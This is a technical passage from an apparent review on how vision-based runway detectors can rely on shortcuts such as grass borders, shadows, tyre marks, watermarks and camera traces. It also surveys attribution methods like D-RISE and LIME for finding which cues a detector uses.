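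Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for a simplified two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ, where a is the scale at which the cue appears in the input and μ increases with the cue's predictivity. A cue that is right 95 percent of the time has μ = 1.64, and one right 85 percent of the time has μ = 1.04. The less predictive cue therefore dominates once its scale is more than about 1.6 times that of the other. This ratio can't be converted directly into pixels, but when a distant runway is only a few pixels wide, its surroundings are much larger than it is.

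The preference also appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify birds shown against land or water. The more reliable the background was in training, the worse the network did on birds with mismatched backgrounds, and its accuracy fell more steeply than that of a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on these images. These experiments tested image classifiers rather than runway detectors, so they give only a reason to suspect that runway detectors have the same preference.

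### The grass border

A shortcut can distinguish runways from look-alikes better than the intended cue does. Suppose a dataset contains 500 runways and 500 look-alikes, such as taxiways and sections of highway. Runway markings are visible on 80 percent of the runways and seem to be present on 5 percent of the look-alikes. A grass border appears on 98 percent of the runways and 10 percent of the look-alikes.

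At desert airports, only 5 percent of runways have a grass border, and nothing else changes. The table gives test results for another 500 runways and 500 look-alikes at these airports.

| Rule: accept a strip if it has | Runways accepted | Look-alikes rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy at desert airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 400 | 475 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| A grass border | 490 | 450 | 94% | 47.5% |

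The grass rule finds only 25 of the 500 desert runways. It is less accurate than rejecting every strip, which would be correct 50 percent of the time.

It might seem that a detector with access to both cues would avoid this problem. But suppose that, among runways and among look-alikes, the two cues occur independently. For a strip with markings and no grass, the odds that it is a runway are

$$\frac{0.80}{0.05} \times \frac{0.02}{0.90} \approx 0.36$$

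so the best guess is that it is not one. For a strip with grass and no markings, the odds are about 2.1, and the best guess is a runway. Whenever the cues disagree, then, the statistically best answer follows the grass. The markings still affect the detector's confidence, since grass and markings together give odds of about 157, but adding them to the grass rule doesn't change a single yes-or-no answer.

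### Four classes of visual concept

The example was based on the assumption that markings are a proper cue and grass is not. Cappi and colleagues propose making that judgement for runways by sorting the visual elements of an image, which they call concepts, according to their role in how people recognise a runway. Engineers can then use explanation methods to identify the concepts behind a detector's correct answers, and act according to each concept's class.

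| Class | Role | Runway examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Fundamental; if even one is absent, the object is not a runway | Four-sided shape, clear boundary with the ground outside, main markings (stripes, number, aiming point) | Add the concept to the list of primary concepts |
| Secondary | Supports a decision but may be absent | Control tower, parallel taxiways, parked aircraft, other runways, tyre marks | Make sure the detector still works without it |
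| Tertiary | Should have no effect, whether present or absent | Colour of surrounding vegetation, nearby buildings, mountains, water | Treat it as a bias and remove it by changing the training data or retraining |
| Quaternary | Typical of a look-alike | On a highway: cars, central divider, road markings, traffic signs | Treat its presence as grounds for rejecting the detection |

Engineers build the quaternary list from the detector's false detections, so it grows as they find new look-alikes. Using it to reject every detection with a vehicle in it would lose some correct ones, because a maintenance truck on a real runway resembles a car on a highway.

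The scheme is more useful than a simple division into relevant and spurious features because it includes cues that a detector may use but must not depend on. However, the same pixels can belong to several classes. Where dark asphalt meets green grass, for example, the clear boundary around the runway is primary, the difference in colour between the runway and its surroundings is secondary, and the colour of the surroundings is tertiary. If an explanation method highlights that edge, an engineer doesn't know whether to accept the cue, test the detector without it or retrain.

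The definition of primary concepts is also too strict. In the grass example, it would reject the 100 runways whose markings aren't visible. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that distance will challenge their list of primary concepts.

### Tyre marks and distant runways

Tyre marks from landings are good evidence of a runway. Cappi and colleagues think people use them too, consciously or not, but class them as secondary because some runways have few marks, for example after resurfacing. They consider it crucial that a detector remain robust when the marks are absent.

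A reasonable reading of "robust" is that removing the tyre marks may lower the detector's confidence, say from 0.95 to 0.80, as long as it still reports the runway and places the box correctly. If the marks had no influence at all, they would be a tertiary concept. The requirement doesn't cover false detections. Dark skid marks on a racetrack or a road might make a detector report a runway that isn't there, and removing tyre marks from pictures of real runways would not reveal this.

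Distance is a harder problem because the threshold stripes, usually about 1.8 metres wide, shrink to one pixel at roughly 1,600 metres in LARD 2.0's sample camera. From there to the far end of the approach cone at 6,000 metres, each stripe is narrower than a pixel. A camera with higher resolution or a narrower field of view would push this limit further out.

Cappi and colleagues accept that the useful concepts change along the approach. From a few kilometres away, they expect people to use the runway's shape, its larger markings, the airport as a whole and the control tower. At a few hundred metres, the stripes and runway number become useful. From far away, a highway can have the shape and clear boundary of a runway, and the differences in markings may be invisible. The cars and signs that would identify it as a highway would also be hard to see.

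At that range, the surroundings may be the best evidence available. If only the control tower and taxiways distinguish a runway from a highway, no detector can meet the requirement to work without them. Engineers must then either reduce the maximum distance or accept the dependence and perhaps add a visible airport layout to the operational design domain (ODD). Since distance is already a declared parameter, they could also classify concepts separately for each distance range. For example, a control tower might be an acceptable cue at five kilometres but unnecessary at 500 metres.

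Removing the surroundings from the training images can lower accuracy, so it isn't a simple fix for shortcuts. Ford, Hutchison and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery*, trained classifiers on ships, planes, vehicles and other objects seen from above. Those trained on whole image crops reached 88.2 percent accuracy, and those trained on the object's pixels alone reached 81.2 percent. Ford and colleagues suspect that the second group, which had not learned to ignore backgrounds because it never saw any in training, mistook background pixels in the evaluation images for parts of the object. The gap in accuracy therefore may not mean that context is valuable.

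### Equal scores, different cues

In the original grass example, the training data favour the shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* classifies such cases as structural failures, because a model can't reach the best score on the development data without using the misleading cue. One of its examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Models trained in the same way should all share such a defect.

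With underspecification, by contrast, arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting values, determine which of several nearly equal rules the model learns. A small change to the grass example produces this situation. Suppose 20 of the 500 runways are at desert airports. A rule that accepts every strip with a grass border is now 92.1 percent accurate, and one that accepts every strip with either grass or markings is 92.2 percent accurate. The expected difference is less than one strip in the set of 1,000, too small for an ordinary test to detect. At desert airports, however, the grass rule is still 47.5 percent accurate, while the grass-or-markings rule is about 83 percent accurate.

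The paper tests for the same effect in real networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread varied with the type of alteration, and for altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted accuracy on altered ones weakly at best, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably have given the most robust one.

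Another experiment is closer to the problem of an undeclared camera. It compared ten models that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs, again differing only in their random starting values. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Neither experiment involved runways, but developers of runway detectors also choose between trained models by their scores on held-out images.

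Those scores can't expose a shortcut if the test images contain the same correlation as the training images. LARD 2.0 uses different airports for training and testing, but this does not remove cues that most of the airports share. Because the dataset draws on the world's busiest airports, tyre marks are probably common in both sets. A detector that needs tyre marks could then score as well as one that doesn't, and the difference would appear only on a freshly resurfaced runway or at a quiet airfield.

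## What evidence is there that runway detectors rely on undeclared factors?

If a runway detector does worse at a new airport, the score doesn't show which feature of the airport caused the drop. The ground, paving, markings and buildings have usually all changed at once, and a detector is supposed to use some of these. To find out whether it depends on grass, for example, an experimenter has to change the grass and leave the rest of the image alone.

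If a detector's score drops when the grass in an image is changed, the detector is sensitive to the grass. For grass to be a shortcut, it must also have predicted the runway's position in the training data. For example, a detector trained on images without lens flare may fail when flare appears, but it can't have learned to use flare to find runways.

Changing one cue at a time can miss combined effects, such as the effect of pale concrete surrounded by pale sand. The main experiments on runway detectors compare whole airports or whole image sources rather than single cues, so they give good evidence that undeclared factors matter but little about which ones.

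### Detectors trained only at Lisbon

Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, trained detectors on simulated images of a single airport and then changed the conditions. The researchers, from Saab and Mälardalen University in Sweden, took ADS-B data, the position reports that airliners broadcast in flight, from aircraft landing at Lisbon in January 2021. They used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to render the view from positions like these. Each training set had 8,000 images, all set at 2 p.m. with no clouds and with the aircraft flying level and pointed straight along the runway.

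Lindén and colleagues ran the main test on two of the resulting detectors, both versions of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. One was trained on the recorded positions, and the other on positions moved at random within a box 40 metres across. The test used new image sets, each varying one parameter.

| Parameter varied | Values in the test | Treatment in the first LARD ODD |
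|---|---|---|
| Roll | −7° to 7° | Declared, and within its range |
| Pitch | 0° to 10° above the horizon | Declared, but almost entirely outside its range |
| Yaw | −20° to 20° | Declared, but wider than its range |
| Time of day | 06:30 to 19:00 | Daylight only, with no range for the sun's position |
| Clouds | X-Plane's categories 0 to 5 | The ODD excludes clouds |
| Airport | Paris-Orly; Hamad International in Doha | Undeclared, apart from conditions on the runway |

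Changing the airport lowered the score by far the most. The score dropped sharply at Orly and fell further at Hamad, to a fraction of its Lisbon value. Several other parameters had a clear but much smaller effect. Attitude mattered more close to the runway, while clouds and time of day mattered more at a distance. Lindén and colleagues give the exact scores only in charts and refer to a master's thesis by Tagebrand and Gustafsson Ek for further detail.

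Lindén and colleagues reasonably conclude that the airport is the most important parameter to vary, but "airport" in this test covers everything that was constant at Lisbon and different elsewhere. That includes the runway's width, length, paving and markings, as well as the ground, buildings, terrain and any water nearby. The sun's height at a given clock time also differs between cities. Hamad has two parallel runways, so if the labels marked only one of them, a correct box around the other counted as an error. The aircraft's positions may also have changed. Lindén and colleagues mention that developers can reuse positions from one airport at another, but they don't state whether they did so for these two test sets.

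They also observe that Lisbon looks more like Orly than like Hamad, which fits the order of the scores. But with only two new airports, almost any list of differences could be made to fit.

The design made a large drop likely, because a detector that has seen only one airport can succeed by learning what that airport looks like, and its training does not penalise this. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about a detector trained at a hundred or more airports. Lindén and colleagues describe a more varied training set as the obvious next step but do not report trying one.

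Lindén and colleagues' work with real images had a similar limitation. They took frames from ten videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta and repeatedly trained on seven videos, validated on two and tested on the last. The average score was 78.53 out of 100 with real images alone and 79.47 when the detector had first trained on synthetic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since every video showed the same airport, a detector that recognised Skavsta's surroundings could have done as well as one that recognised runways. They suggest that testing on a runway absent from training would be more realistic.

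### Same approaches, different image sources

LARD 2.0 allows a cleaner comparison because Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same poses at the same airports in all five image sources. Changing the source therefore leaves the declared geometry almost unchanged. They trained five detectors on one source each, one on all five sources, and five that each left out one source.

The X-Plane detector was clearly the weakest of the single-source detectors on the full test set because it transferred poorly to other sources. The detectors trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain, did reasonably well on each other's images. They did less well on images from Flight Simulator and Google Earth Studio, which add three-dimensional objects.

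Detectors trained on four of the five sources usually performed nearly as well as the detector trained on all five, even on images from the source left out. None of them beat the five-source detector on average. Bougacha and colleagues take this as a sign that every source contributes something. The result may also reflect the amount of training data, since leaving out a source removes roughly a fifth of the images.

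The number of images doesn't explain the X-Plane detector's failure, since the Bing Maps detector did better with the fewest images of any source. Bougacha and colleagues suggest that the X-Plane detector overfitted to the simulator's three-dimensional runway models and their textures. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not separately test the several ways X-Plane differs from the other sources.

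| Possible cause | How it could mislead the detector | A change that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Runway models | The detector learns how X-Plane builds a runway's edges and markings | Replace the runway model and keep the surroundings |
| Textures | The detector learns X-Plane's artwork for paving or ground | Exchange the textures and keep all shapes |
| Lighting | A simulator calculates light and shadow, while a satellite photograph already contains them | Move the sun or switch off shadows |
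| Scene geometry | Buildings and trees stand upright in a simulator but lie flat in Bing Maps and ArcGIS | Remove the upright objects |

Label errors are a less likely cause. Each source places the runways slightly differently, so Bougacha and colleagues calculated separate corner coordinates for each. If a sideways error of 3 metres remained on a runway 45 metres wide, the correct and shifted boxes would share 42 metres of width and together cover 48, giving an intersection over union of about 0.88 at any distance. The X-Plane detector did badly even at a threshold of 0.5, well below that.

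The runway's appearance fits the definition of a shortcut better than a property of the whole image does. In X-Plane's images, the simulator's paving texture shows where the runway is, so training rewards a detector for learning it. But the texture isn't part of what makes something a runway, and images from other sources don't have it. A slight colour cast over the whole image doesn't help locate the runway. A detector trained on images with the cast could still fail on images without it, but this would be sensitivity rather than a shortcut.

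### X-Plane against real photographs

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that X-Plane images can be useful training material for real landings, although the X-Plane result in LARD 2.0 might suggest otherwise. They trained one Faster R-CNN detector on 1,000 real photographs from 19 airports and another on 10,000 X-Plane 12 images from 199 airports. The real photographs came from a newer Airbus collection, taken from an aircraft with cameras during landings in the United States. They tested both detectors on real photographs of eight airports that appeared in neither training set, 200 taken by day and 200 at night.

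The table gives average precision over the usual range of thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training images | Real daytime images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, by day | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| X-Plane, by day | 59.04 | Not reported |
| X-Plane, half by day and half at night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Real and X-Plane, by day | 65.25 | Not reported |
| Real by day, X-Plane by day and at night | 66.77 | 43.38 |

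By day, the detector trained on X-Plane and the one trained on real photographs differed by only 0.44 points. That difference is too small to mean much with eight airports, and the X-Plane detector was trained on ten times as many images from ten times as many airports. Even so, its performance did not collapse on real runways.

This doesn't contradict Bougacha and colleagues, who tested their detectors on synthetic images from other sources. Bing Maps images may differ from X-Plane images in ways that real photographs do not, such as having flattened buildings. Chigot and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, which they think may have given it features suited to real images. The two studies used different detectors as well. Image source evidently matters, but its effect depends on the detector's earlier training and on the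 images it is given afterwards.

LARD's ODD excludes night, but the night results are still informative because the airports stayed the same. The detector trained on real daytime photographs lost more than 43 points at night. Chigot and colleagues point out that a runway keeps its shape after dark but not its texture and colours, so the detector had probably not learned to rely on shape alone. Darkness also hides edges and makes lights visible instead of paint, so the drop could come from any of these changes.

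Adding X-Plane images, half of them at night, raised the night score to over 43 with no real night photographs in training. But the added images also covered many more airports. Chigot and colleagues don't report the night score of a detector whose X-Plane training images were all daytime, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the night images.

### Watermarks and cockpit cameras

A dataset can also contain cues from the way its images were made. The Google Earth Studio images in the first LARD dataset have a watermark, which Ducoffe and colleagues expect users to remove by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom of each image. This is sensible because the watermark depends on the image source and is irrelevant to runway detection. But their paper reports no detector results, so it provides no evidence that a detector used the watermark.

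The watermark would be a poor shortcut within LARD's synthetic images. Every image has the watermark and contains a runway, so the watermark can't help a detector tell whether a runway is present. It doesn't reveal the runway's position either. But if developers added runway-free pictures from another source, the watermark would predict the presence of a runway, and a detector could learn to report runways only in images that have it. That detector would miss runways in real footage, which has no watermark.

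The runways in LARD's 103 real frames tend to sit slightly off-centre, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit. A detector that had learned from the synthetic images to expect runways near the centre would be at a disadvantage on these frames.

A poor score on the real frames wouldn't prove that the detector relied on the runway's position, because those frames differ from the synthetic images in other ways. Most are 16:9, while the synthetic images are nearly square. Cappi and colleagues note that parts of the cockpit can hide a corner of the runway in real images but never do in the synthetic ones. The weather, lens and video compression also differ. Cropping a single image in different ways would be a more direct test, since it would change the runway's position and little else. Neither LARD paper reports such a test, so the watermark and the off-centre position remain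 possible cues.

The same applies to Google's undisclosed processing of its satellite pictures, which outside researchers can't switch off to see what difference it makes. Cappi and colleagues leave the comparison of synthetic and real images to future work.

### Traces of cameras and software

JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing, and a camera's sensor and lens alter pixel values in regular ways, leaving some traces that people cannot see. Recent research on general computer vision has tested whether networks detect these traces and whether they use them.

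Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other software uses for tasks such as classification. They processed images in known ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the embedding alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the embedding contains a trace of that processing.

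Classifiers using encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, could identify which of six JPEG compression levels an image had with over 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 17 percent by chance. They also exceeded 80 percent for sharpening and resizing, where chance is 33 percent.

Cameras are harder to test because people photograph different things with different equipment, so a classifier might recognise a bird and guess a long lens. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95 percent of each image, which removed nearly all recognisable content. Using only the remaining border, a classifier could still name the camera's manufacturer more than 20 percent of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 percent of the time with some. Chance among the nine manufacturers was 11 percent.

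A trace in the embedding doesn't necessarily affect the answer. To test whether it does, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, varied how closely JPEG compression was tied to class in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into classes. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each class. They then recompressed the training images, giving a chosen share of each class its assigned combination and the rest a random one. Compression was unrelated to class when the share was zero, and predicted class as well as the 22 combinations allowed when it was 100 percent.

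A ResNet-50 was trained on each version of the dataset. As the planted link between compression and label became stronger, the network became less accurate on the original test images and more accurate on test images with the same link as its training set. The two sets of test images showed the same subjects and differed only in compression, so the network had learned to use compression as a cue. This kind of evidence is missing for watermarks in runway images.

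The networks also became more sensitive to traces that had no planted link to class. As the link between compression and class grew stronger, a classifier could more accurately recover the camera's make, the lens aperture and the amount of resizing from the networks' embeddings. Stojnić and colleagues infer that networks learn a broad range of low-level signals, not just the one that is useful in training. A developer who checked only for compression might therefore miss a sensitivity to cameras.

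Weak links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Stojnić and colleagues measured each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The natural link between JPEG settings and class is only 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet, weaker than the weakest link they planted. Camera settings can have stronger links. In a sample of 6.4 million captioned web photographs, the value was 0.255. Photographs of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than those of plots of land. When the researchers selected images to strengthen this link to 0.396, camera differences interfered more with recognition. Weakening it to 0.166 tended to reduce the interference.

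Neither paper tested runway detectors. Their findings may still be relevant because Lindén and colleagues and Chigot and colleagues both built their runway detectors on a ResNet-50 pretrained on general photographs, and such a network may keep its sensitivity to camera traces. But further training on runways can change which cues the network uses, and different cues are useful in a runway dataset. In LARD 2.0, each source shows the same airports from the same poses, so a detector would gain little from using traces of the source or its compression as shortcuts for locating the runway.

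Compression could still harm a detector by damaging the image, whatever cues the detector has learned. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and a runway at the far end of LARD 2.0's approach cone is about 7 pixels wide, so heavy compression can blur it into the ground.

### The shadow on the taxiing camera

The clearest test of a visible, named factor in aviation comes from TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a camera on the right wing, and an ordinary controller uses those estimates to steer. The network doesn't have to find a distant runway, so its weaknesses may not carry over to a runway detector.

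In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which TaxiNet failed. They ran tests in the X-Plane flight simulator, using the VerifAI toolkit to generate the conditions and record the results. The tests varied the aircraft's starting position and orientation, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

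The system succeeded in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values, the controller passed all the failed cases they had found, so the fault lay with the network.

Some of the network's failures were easy to explain, such as its poor performance in the dim early morning. It was harder to explain why, in the early afternoon, the network did badly under a clear sky, when the images were bright and sharp, and better under dark stratus clouds. At 8 a.m. it did better under a clear sky. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different hours and saw that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under heavy cloud.

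To check this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with X-Plane's usual shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared when they switched the shadows off.

The search parameters did not include shadow, which depended on the time of day, the clouds and the shape of the aircraft. Someone had to notice it in the images before anyone could test it. A table of results by hour and cloud type would have shown the strange pattern but not its cause.

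The experiment shows that shadows caused the errors, but not that the network had learned to use shadows as a guide to its position, which would have required a link between shadows and position in the training data. Fremont and colleagues describe the network as confused by the shadow, and it may only have been confused. Retraining supports this reading, because a new version trained on images from a wide range of hours and weather performed consistently through the day. The X-Plane setting also switches off every shadow in the scene, so the test points to the aircraft's own shadow only because the researchers had seen that one moving across the images.

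Fremont and colleagues also placed a tyre mark on the runway and varied its position and appearance, but it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, so they dropped it from the later tests. This result applies to one artificial mark and one network. A runway detector could still depend on tyre marks because they help to distinguish a runway from a road, a task TaxiNet does not perform.

TaxiNet also had trouble with a feature specific to the test airport, an intersection about 1,450 metres along the runway where another runway interrupts the painted lines. Aircraft that started near this point veered off the runway completely. Retraining on a general set of images did not solve the problem. Retraining with extra images from around the intersection kept most aircraft on the runway, but they still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Fremont and colleagues attribute the failure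 to the missing markings. This is likely, but they did not restore the lines to confirm it.

A later paper, *VeriX* (2022), used an explanation method to analyze the outputs of a separate, simpler network trained on TaxiNet images. It did not repeat the shadow experiment.

### Single-factor tests on runway detectors

The closest equivalent for runway detectors is Dario and colleagues' test with corrupted images, which left the airport, pose and scenery unchanged. The extra errors under sensor noise and defocus are direct evidence that at least one runway detector is sensitive to undeclared factors. However, the test provides no evidence about shortcuts, because noise and blur don't indicate where a runway is.

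None of these runway studies changed the grass, the control tower, the tyre marks or a building's shadow while keeping the rest of the image fixed. Cappi and colleagues don't test a detector against their requirement that ground colour should have no effect. These studies therefore provide no controlled evidence of whether a runway detector uses a specific undeclared cue as a shortcut or ignores it.

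Flight simulators make such tests practical. Fremont and colleagues needed only a rendering option to remove the shadows, and Bougacha and colleagues plan to use the simulators in LARD 2.0 to vary lighting and seasonal appearance. Changing the season would alter the grass without moving the runway or buildings, although snow could also cover the markings.

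## How can one discover which cues a detector uses?

Experimenters can change the grass or remove a shadow in a flight simulator, but they must first suspect that the detector uses that cue, as Fremont and colleagues did when they noticed the taxiing aircraft's own shadow. Finding an unsuspected cue in a test set of 50,000 images requires a more systematic search.

Engineers can search for these cues in three ways. They can use attribution methods to mark the parts of an image that influenced a detection. They can use concept and latent-factor methods to look for properties, such as a colour or a texture, in the network or the data. They can also group the detector's failures by appearance and see what each group shares. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from general computer vision, and none alone proves that a detector depends on a cue.

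### Hiding parts of the image

The most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it and run the detector again. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did this for image classifiers with many random masks. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended the method to detectors and called it D-RISE. It needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a commercial model whose internals are secret. It has five steps:

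1. Choose the box to explain, called the target.
2. Make a mask from a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, in which each cell is visible with probability 0.5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which softens the cell edges, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that hidden parts turn black, and run the detector.
4. Score each box that the detector now proposes by its similarity to the target, and keep the highest score.
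5. Repeat with thousands of masks, usually 5,000, and add the masks together, each weighted by its score. The sum is a heat map.

The similarity between the target t and a new box j is

$$s = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \times \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \times O_j$$

where L is the position of a box, P is its list of class probabilities, and O is its objectness, the probability that the box contains any object at all. Because the three factors are multiplied, one low value is enough to make the score low. A new box that has the right class, an overlap of 0.8 and an objectness of 0.9 scores 0.72.

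This formula must be changed for most runway detectors. With only one class, P has a single entry, and the middle factor equals 1 however unsure the detector is. YOLOv3, which Petsiuk and colleagues used, has a separate objectness score that still falls when the detector is unsure, but the newer YOLO versions in LARD 2.0 don't. The formula would then measure only overlap, and because one of the thousands of low-confidence candidate boxes is nearly always in about the right place, the heat map would be almost flat. Multiplying by the runway probability would solve this.

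Dividing the sum by the number of masks that showed a pixel gives the average score when that pixel was visible. Suppose the score averages 0.7 when a patch of grass is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The grass gets 0.7, and a patch of sky that doesn't affect the score gets the overall average, 0.6. About 2,500 of the 5,000 masks show any given patch, so if scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each average is only about 0.006.

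Petsiuk and colleagues tested the method on a shortcut they had added deliberately. They placed a coloured dot in one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO and trained YOLOv3 on the result. On unmarked images, mAP fell by about 11 percent for hydrants and 13 percent for stop signs, in relative terms. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector could report another hydrant in empty background, and the heat map correctly highlighted the dot. The heat map also showed that the dot did not cause one error, in which the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle; the top of the hydrant resembled a bottle top.

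They also cropped and aligned the heat maps of all detected hydrants and averaged them. The average had a bright spot in the top-left corner, which an engineer could have noticed without knowing about the dot. In ordinary COCO images, the average for sinks was bright above the box, because the labels leave out the tap and the detector had learned to use it. Averaging the maps for near and distant runways separately might likewise show whether a detector regularly uses the ground on either side. But a dot in a fixed corner is easier to find this way than grass or a control tower, which vary much more in shape and position.

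D-RISE can also explain a missed detection. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a backpack that the detector had missed, the saliency map highlighted the straps, so the detector had found some evidence for the backpack but not enough to report it. For a missed runway, a similar map could help show whether the detector recognised the threshold markings or nothing at all.

The method is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a Tesla V100 graphics card. At 70 seconds each, processing half the images in LARD 2.0 would take more than six weeks.

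Resolution is a bigger problem for distant runways. In a LARD 2.0 image, each cell of a 16-by-16 grid is 64 pixels wide, while a 45-metre runway is about 20 pixels wide at two kilometres and 7 at six. A mask that hides the runway usually hides the ground beside it too, so the map can't separate their effects. Cells 7 pixels wide would require a grid of more than 21,000 cells, and finer grids need more masks.

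### Gradients and what the scores measure

Gradient-based methods use the network's internals. The gradient of a detection score with respect to a pixel measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and one backward pass calculates it for all pixels. Grad-CAM uses gradients at an intermediate layer, where the network has reduced the image to a stack of coarse feature maps. It weights these maps by their gradients and adds them up.

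Petsiuk and colleagues compared both approaches with D-RISE on YOLOv3's detections in COCO. They used a pointing test, which counts how often the brightest point of the map lies on the object. They also removed pixels from the image in order of brightness on the map (deletion) or added them to an empty image in that order (insertion). In both cases, they tracked how quickly the detection changed.

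| Method | Brightest point inside the box | Brightest point on the object | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.046 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.076 | 0.41 |
| D-RISE | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.044 | 0.56 |

D-RISE's large lead in the pointing test is of little use to someone looking for shortcuts. If a detector uses grass to find runways, a correct heat map peaks on the grass and fails the test. The deletion and insertion tests are more relevant because they measure how removing or restoring pixels affects the detector, and in deletion the plain gradient does nearly as well as D-RISE.

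Grad-CAM did badly partly because one feature map in YOLOv3 holds evidence for many detections, so Grad-CAM highlighted every object of a similar category. At an airport with parallel runways, it might highlight both when the engineer had asked about one. Neither gradient nor masking methods are clearly better for every model. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient maps are imprecise and masking maps are noisy for newer detectors that combine text with images.

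### BE-LIME and its relatives

Bougacha and colleagues cite one attribution study on runway detectors, *Explainable Object Detection for Aircraft Visual Landing System Based on BE-LIME Method* by Chen, Zhang, Dong and Liu (2025). They say only that it studies the explainability of models trained on LARD. They don't describe its procedure or name any cue it found, so their citation isn't evidence for or against a particular cue.

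Judging by its name, BE-LIME is a variant of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a common masking method. LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and hides random sets of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$f(x') \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

Here f(x') is the model's score for the masked image, and sᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A large positive βᵢ means that the patch raises the score. Superpixels tend to follow visible edges, so a strip of grass can be its own patch, which D-RISE's square cells don't allow. But the equation adds a separate effect for each patch, so it can't represent a case where pale sand matters only beside pale concrete.

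Plain LIME also has difficulty with detectors. *Det-LIME* (2026), which adapts LIME for marine mammal detection, notes that random sampling can make explanations unstable and that plain LIME can't explain each detected object separately. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adds that explaining a detection requires accounting for the box's position as well as its class. More samples should reduce the instability, since *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proved that LIME's explanations settle around a fixed result as the number of samples grows. That result resembles a gradient-based explanation summed over each superpixel, so LIME and gradient-based methods may agree more than their procedures suggest.

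Some adaptations of LIME could hide a shortcut. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on wildlife monitoring, uses a version that gives more weight to patches near a detection and suppresses distant background. This makes the maps cleaner, but the map for an approach image could omit a control tower that the detector was using. Anyone who applies a LIME variant to runway detectors should check for such a step before concluding that the background doesn't matter.

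### Roofs and shadows in aerial images

The closest detailed example from aerospace research concerns vehicles, not runways. In *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a graduation project with the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Ben Hassine (2025) trained a YOLO11 detector on 748 aerial photographs with 215,986 labelled vehicles. The detector reached an mAP of 0.78 at the 0.5 threshold. Ben Hassine then compared masking methods, including D-RISE, with gradient-based methods.

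The explanations showed that the detector relied mainly on vehicle roofs, shadows and surroundings. For some false detections, they highlighted white areas and shadows that resembled those of white trucks. For some missed vehicles, they highlighted nearby buildings, which had lowered the detector's confidence.

Masking methods gave faithful explanations but needed 1,000 to 5,000 detector runs per explanation, while existing gradient methods were fast but marked the wrong places. Ben Hassine's method traces each output back to the part of the image that could have affected it. Its faithfulness scores of 0.589 to 0.868 matched or exceeded those of the masking methods, and it was about ten times faster. The scores come from insertion and deletion tests, which measure how much the highlighted pixels influence the output but not whether the detector should use them, so a faithful map of a detector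 that relies on a shortcut will highlight the shortcut.

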